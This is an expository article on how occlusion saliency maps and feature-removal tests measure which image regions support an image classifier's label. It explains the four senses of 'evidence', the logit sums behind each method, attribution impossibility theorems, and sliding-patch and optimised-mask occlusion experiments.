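# Feature-removal tests and occlusion saliency as evidence about image classifiers

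## What it means for part of an image to be evidence for a class

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability attached. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Their developers set up a training process that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's labels match the ones people gave to a large collection of photographs. They don't write rules for recognising a dog, for example. The trained network can be very accurate, but nobody can tell just by inspecting it which part of a picture led to a label. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, have proposed many procedures for finding out.

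Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the photograph shows a dog wearing a collar and standing on grass. (Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection with a thousand classes, would name a breed, but a single class "dog" keeps the example simple.) The dog's head is the most obvious reason for the label. The collar might also have helped, since few other animals wear one, and so might the grass, if many of the dogs in the training photographs stood on some. One way to check is to hide a part of the photograph, such as the head, and see how the score for "dog" changes. Another is to switch off the weak activations inside the network and see whether those that remain at the head's location still support "dog". Both checks can be carried out correctly and still disagree about the same photograph, because "evidence" covers several different claims. Telling these claims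 apart requires some knowledge of how the network gets from pixels to a label.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs for image classifiers, passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of pattern detectors, or channels, at every position in the picture. At each position, a detector takes the numbers from a small neighbourhood, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the products. Most networks then replace a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation.

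In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a unit multiplies the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and adds the results, giving an activation of about 0.67. A neighbouring unit with three negative weights gets a total of about −3 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's output as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each layer takes the previous layer's cube as input, so an activation deep in the network has a position but may depend on a wide area of the image around it.

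A typical convolutional classifier ends by averaging each channel over all positions and using a last set of weights to turn the averages into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum over all classes. With only two classes, logits of 8 for "dog" and 4 for "sheep" give "dog" a probability of 98.2%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the "sheep" logit fell, even if nothing in the picture became more dog-like.

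A vision transformer computes its logits differently. It cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a patch token. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no place in the picture. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, and the layer adds its result to what each token already held. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) explains that most such classifiers apply their final weights, the classification head, only to the class token of the last layer. In these classifiers, information from the dog's head can affect the logits only if attention carries it into the class token.

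"Feature" is the hardest of the basic terms to define. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of units, and often for a single unit. A feature is interesting because its activation signals some pattern in the image. In InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, the paper describes early features that respond to curves and later ones that respond to floppy ears, and it traces how the network builds a dog-head detector out of detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But not every unit responds to a single kind of pattern, and one in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

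Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much of a network consists of meaningful features. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the mixed units as a sign that single neurons are the wrong parts to divide a network into. So "the floppy-ear feature" is a person's hypothesis about what a number represents, and any test that switches features off relies on such hypotheses and carries over their mistakes.

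### Four claims under one word

Papers on classifiers use "evidence" in different senses. For Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, class evidence is a number that a small patch adds to a logit. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write of removing evidence from an image by blurring or cropping it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, report that networks find strong class-evidence in scattered pixels that look meaningless to people. A region can be evidence in one of these senses without being evidence in the others.

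A region is *necessary* if the classifier no longer gives the class once the region is removed. It is *sufficient* if the classifier still gives the class when only that region remains. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both terms precisely and adds the condition that the region must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also qualify. Without that condition, the whole image would always count as sufficient, which is uninformative. The paper also allows the minimal sufficient region to be empty, as it is when the classifier labels a completely blank image "dog".

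Both definitions depend on what "gone" means, since a classifier needs some value at every pixel. The values that replace the hidden pixels, called the fill, are part of the image it classifies. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a plain green fill, which may suggest grass and so raise the score of any class that often appears with grass. This is a real concern when the image shows a dog on a lawn.

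*Direct support* is the amount that features located at a region add to the class logit through the network's own weights. This amount can be calculated exactly in BagNets, a family of networks built by Brendel and Bethge. A BagNet scores each small patch (33 pixels across in the largest version) for every class without using information from the rest of the image, then averages the scores to get the logits. Brendel and Bethge found from the patch scores that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up.

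Ordinary networks complicate this in two ways. First, activations at the position of the dog's head may also depend on the collar and the lawn, so a feature's location in the network is only a rough guide to the pixels that produced it. The same is true of transformers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) splits the final representation into contributions from individual tokens, and notes that these are tokens at the input of some inner component, not patches of the photograph. Second, a feature can matter without making a direct contribution. An early curve detector may add nothing to the "dog" logit itself but be indispensable to the dog-head detector that does. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), which measures direct contributions in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, deliberately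 leaves out such indirect effects.

The remaining claim is that the region is *what a person would call evidence*. Most people would point to the dog's head, might mention the collar, and would probably not bring up the grass. No calculation on the network can establish this claim, because it is about people. A region can also predict the class well without being what people would call evidence. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a collection in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Snow is an excellent clue within that collection, but few people would accept it as a reason for calling the animal a bear.

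These claims can diverge widely for the dog photograph, even in a classifier far simpler than any real one. Suppose the classifier has only two classes, "dog" and "sheep", and each region of the picture adds a fixed amount to each logit, much as in a BagNet. Suppose also that hiding a region removes exactly its own contribution and that the fill adds nothing. The numbers in this example are invented. The logits for the whole photograph are 8 for "dog" and 4 for "sheep".

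| Region | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "sheep" | Label with the region hidden | Label with only the region kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0 | dog (5 to 4) | dog (3 to 0) |
| Body | 3 | 1 | dog (5 to 3) | dog (3 to 1) |
| Collar | 1 | 0 | dog (7 to 4) | dog (1 to 0) |
| Grass | 1 | 3 | dog (7 to 1) | sheep (1 to 3) |
| Head and body together | 6 | 1 | sheep (2 to 3) | dog (6 to 1) |

No single region is necessary, not even the head, because the body compensates when the head is hidden. Someone who hid one region at a time and checked only the label would therefore conclude that no region mattered. The collar and the grass each directly add one unit to the "dog" logit, but only the collar is sufficient, because the grass adds more to "sheep". Hiding the grass lowers the "dog" logit from 8 to 7 but raises the probability of "dog" from 98.2% to 99.8%, so whether the grass counts as evidence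 for or against "dog" depends on which number one uses. A person would also rank the head well above the body, which the table does not reflect.

The collar also shows how fragile sufficiency can be. Alone it gives "dog", but adding the grass back makes the score 2 to 3 and flips the label to "sheep", although the full photograph is labelled "dog". This also happens outside our made-up example. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybird in which a small set of pixels is enough for the right label, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. In real networks, unlike in the table, hiding one region can also change what the others contribute.

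Dabkowski and Gal's seal example shows that three of the claims can differ for a real classifier. They compared the smallest region of one picture that alone allows a confident label with the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The first region was tiny, showing parts of one seal's face, with whiskers. It was sufficient for the classifier to be over 90% confident in "seal", but by their account even a person would struggle to recognise it. Removing it would not have been enough to prevent a confident label, because the region they had to remove was much larger.

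### The procedures in brief

Occlusion covers or replaces part of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records the change in the class score. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes the classic version by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who moved a small grey square across the picture and plotted the drop in score at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the large drops came at the dog's face. This plot is one kind of saliency map, which gives each part of an image a number for its importance to the output. Papers often describe these maps as showing where a network "looks", but that description doesn't specify which of the four claims the numbers are meant to support.

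Gradient maps are also saliency maps, but making one doesn't require covering any of the image. A single backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, uses gradients for the channels of an inner layer and produces a blurrier map of where the influential channels are active. Removing a whole collar is a much larger change, so a gradient map and an occlusion map can differ for that reason alone.

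A feature-removal test leaves the pixels unchanged. In its basic form, it sets the weakest activations inside the network to zero and checks whether the rest still support the class. The name describes a family of procedures rather than a standard protocol. An early related method, by Cao and co-authors, searches for a small fraction of activations to keep that makes the class score as high as possible. The positions of those activations then mark the important regions. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects the most important neurons in each layer for a whole class and zeroes the rest on new images. The work on CLIP replaces a component's output with its average over many images instead of zero. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment that removes a single strong feature instead of weak ones. Setting a "snow" unit to zero made a scene classifier less accurate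 on ski resorts.

Zeroing has also been used for purposes other than explanation. To save computation, *Joint Regularization on Activations and Weights for Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2019) zeroes every activation whose magnitude falls below a threshold.

The term "feature removal" is also used in two senses. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, as "feature removal", where the features are the model's inputs, such as a patient's age or the pixels of an image. In a feature-removal test, the features are the ones Olah and colleagues describe, inside the network. Even these tests may differ in the layer they act on, in which activations they count as weak, and in whether "still supports the class" means that the label stays the same or that the logit stays high.

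## What occlusion and feature removal each calculate

Many classifiers end with arithmetic simple enough that both procedures can be written as sums and compared term by term. In the typical convolutional classifier, with its averaged channels and single last set of weights, the logit of a photograph $x$ for class $c$ is

$$f_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{k} w_{ck}\,h_{pk}$$

Here $h_{pk}$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $p$ in the last layer before averaging, $w_{ck}$ is the weight connecting feature $k$ to class $c$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The bias $b_c$ is a constant for class $c$ that is the same for every image. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 features in this layer, so its logit for one class is a sum of about 100,000 products, divided by 49, plus the bias.

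Averaging and weighting are both sums, so they can be done in either order. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to add up the products at each position separately, which gives a map of how much each position adds to a class's score. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies the last layer to each position as if it were a whole image, and shows that the average of these local logits is exactly the logit for the photograph.

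Now take a region $R$, such as the dog's head. The *occlusion effect* is the drop in the logit when a fill replaces the region's pixels:

$$O_c(R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ filled})$$

*Direct support* is the part of the sum that comes from the region's positions:

$$D_c(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in R}\sum_{k} w_{ck}\,h_{pk}$$

A basic feature-removal test at this layer calculates the same sum after setting every activation below a threshold $\tau$ to zero:

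$$D_c^{\tau}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in R}\;\sum_{k:\,h_{pk} \ge \tau} w_{ck}\,h_{pk}$$

$R$ is a patch of pixels in the occlusion effect and the grid positions over that patch in the other two formulas. A position in a late layer, however, usually responds to pixels well beyond those beneath it. Occlusion runs the network a second time on an altered picture, while direct support and its thresholded version need only one run, because everything after these activations is addition and multiplication. These two calculations therefore give no information about how the network would respond to a different picture.

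### Why hiding a region also changes the rest

Write $h'_{pk}$ for the activations after the fill goes in. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the bias, and the remaining terms fall into two groups:

$$O_c(R) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in R}\sum_{k} w_{ck}\,(h_{pk} - h'_{pk})}_{\text{local change}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \notin R}\sum_{k} w_{ck}\,(h_{pk} - h'_{pk})}_{\text{remote change}}$$

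The local change is the region's direct support minus the fill's. The remote change comes from positions outside the region whose activations depended on the hidden pixels. Suppose the head has direct support of 3, the grey square that replaces it has 0.5, and hiding the head also lowers the support from the body's positions by 1. The occlusion effect is then 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. It is certain to equal the region's direct support only if the fill contributes nothing and the rest of the grid stays the same.

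In real networks the rest of the grid often changes a great deal. Karjauv applied the last layer to the positions outside the labelled object in ImageNet photographs, and counted the photographs in which the object's class scored highest at one or more of these positions. With the object visible, the share was 89.2% for Swin, a transformer that averages over positions, and 90.3% for MaxViT, which mixes attention with convolution. With the object masked, the shares fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so much of the evidence at background positions had evidently come from the object. In ResNet-50 the share was only 34.5% with the object visible and fell to 28.7% with it masked. These shares count top-scoring classes rather than sum logits, so they don't measure the remote change itself, but they suggest that direct support leaves out a large part of an object's influence in networks that use attention.

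The remote change can also be negative. Masking the jacamar, a tropical bird, in photographs raised ResNet-50's share of such background predictions from 33.3% to 71.8%. The habitat may have been a cue that the visible bird partly suppressed. But in the one photograph Karjauv examined closely, of a garden spider, the mask itself seems to have caused the rise.

### Two regions that cover for each other

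Some disagreements arise without remote changes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "dog" and "cat", and let the margin, $m$, be the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. The probability of "dog" is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose also that the margin is 12, with the head and the body each contributing 6, and that hiding either one removes exactly the 6 it contributes.

Hiding the head halves the margin but lowers the probability by only 0.0025, from 0.999994 to 0.9975. Hiding the body does the same. Hiding both lowers the margin to 0 and the probability to 0.50. That drop in probability is about a hundred times the sum of the two separate drops. An occlusion map of probabilities would be nearly blank for this photograph, while a map of margins would show a drop of 6 for each region, in agreement with direct support.

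Measuring the margin or the logit doesn't always solve the problem, because a network can also level off before its last layer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output stays the same when either input drops to 0. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a similar effect in an Inception network. When the experimenters scaled photographs up from black, the scores for most of them levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. The top class's logit levelled off as well as its probability. If a late "dog" feature responds as strongly to a head alone as to a head with a body, hiding the body doesn't change that feature's response, and occlusion gives the body a score near zero whether the score is based on the probability, the logit or the margin.

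### Support for one class and suppression of another

A region can also raise the probability of "dog" without adding anything to the "dog" logit. Suppose the logits are 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and that most cats in the training photographs sat indoors, so the features at the grass subtract 2 from the "cat" logit and leave the "dog" logit unchanged. Hiding the grass raises the "cat" logit to 5, which reduces the margin from 2 to 0 and the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.50.

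The grass's direct support for the "dog" logit and its occlusion effect on that logit are both zero, so someone who reads only that logit will find no role for the grass by either procedure. On the margin, both equal 2, because direct support for the margin is the support for "dog" minus the support for "cat", or 0 − (−2).

This agreement depends on where the suppression happens. The grass might instead act earlier in the network, by keeping an "indoor cat" detector at neighbouring positions from switching on. Direct support at the grass would then be zero for both classes, but hiding the grass would still eliminate the margin, entirely because the detector would switch on at those positions. A feature-removal test would also miss this effect, because the cat detector is already at zero and setting other activations to zero in the last layer can't turn it on.

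Occlusion effects can also be negative, as when hiding the grass made "dog" more probable in the sheep example. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues saw this in networks that recognise handwritten digits (*Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, 2022). Replacing the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels with the dataset's average value raised accuracy from 99.03% to 99.6%. This improvement is less surprising because the ranking used the correct label, so it could identify pixels that favoured a wrong answer. The effect also depended on what replaced the pixels.

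### What a threshold takes away

The weights determine whether removing weak activations clears out noise and shows what the class depends on. The table illustrates this with a few invented regions. It omits the factor $1/N$, which scales every term equally.

| Activations at the region | Weights for "dog" | Direct support | Left after a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4, forty of 0.2 | 0.5 for all | 6 | 2 |
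| One of 4, forty of 0.2 | 0.5 for the strong one, −0.5 for the rest | −2 | 2 |
| One of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the top row, the strong activation adds 2 and the forty weak ones add 0.1 each, or 4 in total. The threshold removes the weak activations, which provide two thirds of the region's support. The remaining 2 is enough for a test that requires only positive support, but it might not be for one that requires the same label. Suppose these activations make up the whole "dog" logit and that "cat" has a logit of 3, all from one strong activation. "Dog" wins by 6 to 3 before the threshold is applied, but "cat" wins by 3 to 2 afterwards. If the 3 for "cat" had come from weak activations instead, the threshold would have removed them as well, and "dog" would have won by 2 to 0. So the result for the dog's head depends partly on how the evidence for "cat" is spread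 over features.

Changing the sign of the weak features' weights produces a more serious error. The region now counts against "dog" in the intact network, with direct support of −2, but appears to support "dog" once the weak features are removed.

The threshold keeps large activations regardless of their weights. An activation of 5 with weight zero is easily kept, but it adds nothing to the logit. It might indicate a blurred background, which occurs in photographs of every class and so doesn't help identify the animal. The 0.4 in the bottom row is removed, even though it adds 1.2 to the logit.

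Ranking features by activation, $h_{pk}$, can give a different order from ranking them by contribution, $w_{ck}h_{pk}$. The two orders are guaranteed to match only when all the weights are equal and positive. Contributions also change with the class, because each class has its own weights for the same activations. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a picture of a domed building for which the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

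The scale of an activation is also partly arbitrary. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, doubling everything that feeds a feature and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every logit and contribution unchanged for every photograph. But the feature's activation is now twice as large and may pass a threshold it failed before. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore give different results in a test that ranks by activation. Ranking by contribution solves this problem and the zero-weight problem, but it doesn't help with the forty weak features, whose contributions are individually small and would still disappear together.

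Contributions are this easy to calculate only because the last step is linear. Karjauv notes that with a three-layer head in place of the single set of weights, the local logits no longer average to the logit for the image. In a small ResNet, changing the head barely affected accuracy (71.4% against 70.5%), but the share of object positions where the top-scoring class was correct fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. In a transformer that classifies from the class token alone, every patch has zero direct support by definition, however much it influenced that token through attention.

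Features in earlier layers have no fixed weight for a class, so a common substitute is to multiply each activation by the gradient of the logit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) shows how this can fail. Suppose a unit doubles its input and the network then caps the result at 1. For an input of 1, the unit's activation is 2. Because this is above the cap, a slight change in the activation has no effect and the product is zero, even though removing the unit would drop the output from 1 to 0. The paper's alternative, conductance, adds up the unit's effect on the output as the input rises from 0 to 1, which gives the unit the full score of 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends additive scores to any set of units across several layers, with the total fixed at one. These scores still depend on the rule chosen for passing relevance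 from layer to layer.

### Explanation by removal

In the examples so far, the answer depended on what was removed and which output was read. Covert and colleagues organise their 26 methods by these two choices and a third, how a method summarises the results of many removals. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and they build and compare more than 60 new methods this way.

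On how to remove something, the paper sets a strict standard. Once a method has removed part of the input, the result must not depend on what was there. Blurring fails this requirement, because a large smooth shape such as a mountain remains visible through the blur. A grey square meets it, but so would a square of any other colour, and each may give a different score. Covert and colleagues prove that only one kind of removal is consistent with the laws of probability and with the way real images are distributed. It averages the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the part of the image that remains:

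$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $x_S$ is the part of the image that the method keeps. A grey fill gives the same result as the formula if the parts of an image are independent of one another, the classifier is linear and the grey is the average pixel value, but photographs and neural networks don't meet these conditions. Suppose the method removes the head from a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Nearly everything that could plausibly fill the gap is a dog's head, so the average probability of "dog" would hardly fall. The formula therefore measures the information the head adds to what the rest of the picture already implies, while a grey fill measures how the classifier responds to a picture of a dog with a grey square covering its head.

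Methods also differ in the output they measure, which may be a probability, a logit or the error relative to the true label. Covert and colleagues note that methods for classifiers with many classes often use only the output for the class of interest. If that output is a logit, the method will miss regions like the grass that kept the logit for "cat" low.

The choice of summary matters most when the regions' contributions overlap. In the earlier example, the head and body each add 6 to the margin, and the probability of "dog" is 0.50 with both hidden.

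| Summary | What it compares | Score for each region |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | Both regions with the other one alone | 0.0025 |
| Include one | The region alone with neither region | 0.4975 |
| Shapley value | The average of these two differences | 0.25 |

Standard occlusion removes one region at a time. According to the paper, this can give scores near zero to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group. The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players, averages a region's effect over all the orders in which the regions could be added. Its scores always sum to the total change, here just under 0.5. Covert and colleagues regard it as the most complete summary, but it takes much more computation. Removing one position at a time from a 7 × 7 grid takes 49 extra runs, while an exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of positions,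 about 560 trillion in all, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

Other methods search for a small set of regions that is sufficient or necessary for the label, as Dabkowski and Gal did with the seal. Such a search may pick only one of several correlated regions. For this photograph, a search for the smallest region that keeps the label "dog" could return either the head or the body, and the choice would be arbitrary.

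Covert and colleagues' framework can also describe feature-removal tests, since it applies to any function that can handle missing inputs. Here the function is the last layer, its inputs are the activations, removal means setting activations to zero, and the output is a logit or a label. The basic test removes a single subset of the activations, chosen by activation size before any effect is measured, rather than summarising many removals.

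### What the scores can't predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, two common inferences from a region's score are unreliable. The first is that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output, and the second is that a score of zero means changing the feature would make no difference.

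The family consists of methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ for the separate features $j$ of the input always add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline $\mu$, which may be a single black image or a whole collection of images:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

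A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, meet both conditions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns small changes to one feature, within a chosen distance of its current value. It assumes that the baseline includes values beyond that distance, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that have any given behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear further away. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition because they are piecewise linear.

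A model whose only input is the brightness of one pixel can illustrate the argument. Let the current brightness be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then requires the pixel's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose two networks both output 3 at brightness 1, but around that point one network's output rises as the pixel gets brighter and the other's falls. Away from 1, each network's curve can bend in any way, so both can also output 3 at brightness 0. The pixel then scores 0 in both networks, although brightening it has opposite effects. If both networks output 1 at the baseline instead, the pixel scores 2 in both, and the score still doesn't distinguish them. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

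Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of statistical tests. Someone looks at a score and decides which of two behaviours the model has. Let *specificity* be the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour, and *sensitivity* the chance of correctly recognising the other, each in the worst case over all models in the class. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

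A person who ignored the score and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, the best trade-off the inequality allows. The theorem also covers changes to several features at once, so scoring regions instead of single pixels doesn't avoid it.

The theorem describes the worst case. Its proof constructs awkward models, and training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a simple family of one-variable polynomials, complete and linear methods get the direction of a small change wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained convolutional networks on three standard collections of small images and tried to predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients and the two other local methods in the comparison. On tabular data, the local methods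 sometimes did much better. A slight change to one pixel has little effect on most image classifiers, so the image experiment is probably weaker evidence than the theorem about regions the size of a dog's head.

Other impossibility results concern different weaknesses. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that complete scores need a baseline. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects it, so every score should be zero, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 5. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers strongly correlated features, for which training can produce equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. Averaging over many models makes the scores more stable, but they no longer distinguish features within a correlated group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023)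 proves that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions with one correlated group, while scores for whole groups can. This is a reason to score regions instead of pixels, but doing so doesn't make the scores better at predicting the effects of small changes.

Occlusion is linear but usually not complete, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. In the example of the head and body, the two drops in probability add up to 0.005, not 0.5. The same construction still works against occlusion, because for models that are sums of single-feature functions, removing one feature at a time gives the same scores as a complete and linear method with the fill as its baseline. An occlusion effect measures exactly what happens when a particular fill replaces a particular region, not what would happen if the collar were a little darker or the grass a little longer.

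Some methods remain reliable despite the theorems. Complete and linear methods describe a linear model correctly, so direct support reliably describes the step from the last activations to the logit, though not the step from pixels to activations. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is correct wherever it exists, while Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at the same task. For larger changes, they recommend making the changes and running the model. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can vary, enough runs will detect an effect with a probability as close to one as desired. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and about 20,000 runs can test whether changes of 5% in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed in the worst case grows exponentially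 with the number of pixels, so the same guarantee is impractical for a region as large as the dog's head.

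## Experiments that hide part of the image

An occlusion experiment needs only the classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the classic version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a network identifies the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. Later researchers have changed nearly every part of the procedure, mostly because of doubts about the grey square used to cover part of the image.

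### Sliding a patch across the photograph

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched photograph and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Put a grey square in the top left corner, replacing the pixels under it.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability and the most probable label.
4. Restore the pixels, move the square by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole photograph row by row.
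5. Plot the probability against the position of the square.

For a photograph $W$ pixels wide and high, a patch $s$ pixels wide and a stride of $t$, the number of runs with the patch in place is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-s}{t} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

The table gives the cost for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size.

| Patch width | Stride | Positions per row | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
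| 56 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 196 |
| 32 | 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 32 | 4 | 49 | 2,401 |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the computation but adds little detail, because a 32-pixel patch that moves 4 pixels still covers seven eighths of what it covered before. Patch size matters more. If the dog's head fills a square 60 pixels wide, a 16-pixel patch hides about 7% of it, and the rest may keep the score high. A 100-pixel patch may hide both the head and the collar, and then the map can't separate their effects. A blank area on a map may only mean that the patch was too small, so it's worth repeating the experiment at several sizes.

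Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and published maps for three examples, showing how the classifier's output changed with the square's position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the predicted label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball. They concluded that the network was locating objects within the scene. Three examples can't establish this for photographs in general, but the maps contain a partial control, since the same square lowered the probability of the correct label much less when it covered other parts of the picture.

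For the other two photographs, Zeiler and Fergus also identified the feature that responded most strongly in the network's fifth layer. In the photograph of a car, this feature responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to a wheel. In the photograph of people with a dog, the strongest feature responded to the faces, but the score depended on the dog. A feature-removal test that keeps the strongest activations would have kept the features that responded to the text and the faces.

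They also hid the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared how the network's features changed. In the fifth layer, hiding an eye or the nose changed the features more consistently from dog to dog than hiding a random part did (scores of 0.067 to 0.079 against 0.107, where lower is more consistent). By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared. The result is only suggestive because it comes from five dogs, but the experiment shows that occlusion can also be used to measure what happens inside a network.

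### Masks found by optimisation

A single sliding patch can miss regions that cover for each other. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used an optimiser to choose all the hidden areas together. Their mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it completely. Write $\Phi(x;m)$ for the photograph $x$ after masking and $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$. The optimiser looks for

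$$m^{*} = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + P_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The first term penalises every hidden pixel, and the second decreases as the probability falls, so the solution should be a small region whose removal prevents recognition. Gradient descent finds this region by adjusting the mask over 300 rounds.

In this simple form the method often fails. With one value per pixel, the mask has 50,176 adjustable numbers, and any combination that lowers the probability counts as an improvement under the formula, whether or not it hides the object. Gradient descent can therefore use the mask to create an adversarial input, a picture with small, carefully chosen changes that make a neural network produce an absurd output. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp artefacts in the sky and failed to delete the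 pole. The network no longer recognised either picture, but the masks revealed a weakness on pictures it would almost never be given.

Fong and Vedaldi's answer was to make such patterns hard to draw:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[P_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m))\right]$$

The new middle term, a form of total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values at each position $u$, so it penalises fine swirls more than smooth blobs. The last term averages over small random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph, which disrupt any pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels. The method also optimises a grid of only 28 × 28 values, which it enlarges and blurs to cover the photograph.

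The resulting masks picked out the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck. Another saliency method had highlighted the truck's back bumper. Placing a box according to the learned mask greatly reduced the probability of the truck class, but placing one over the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

A smooth mask also can't show evidence in scattered pixels, which Carter and colleagues found that networks can use. So the extra terms favour explanations that people can read, as well as guarding against artefacts.

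### What to put in the hole

Fong and Vedaldi compared a constant colour, random noise and a heavy blur as fills for the hidden region. They generally used blur, because the other two create sharp contrasts that trigger artefacts more easily. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes another early variant, which uses a sliding patch of random pixel values.

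The fill used to hide part of an image can itself affect the result considerably. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) covered photographs of 196 types of car with either plain grey or realistic cut-outs of leaves, smoke or rubble. For a classifier trained on unobstructed cars, leaves and rubble did more damage than smoke or grey at similar levels of coverage, so the extra damage presumably came from the texture of the cover. Activation maps stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but often moved to the cover when it was leaves or rubble. Grey was the mildest fill, but it isn't necessarily neutral.

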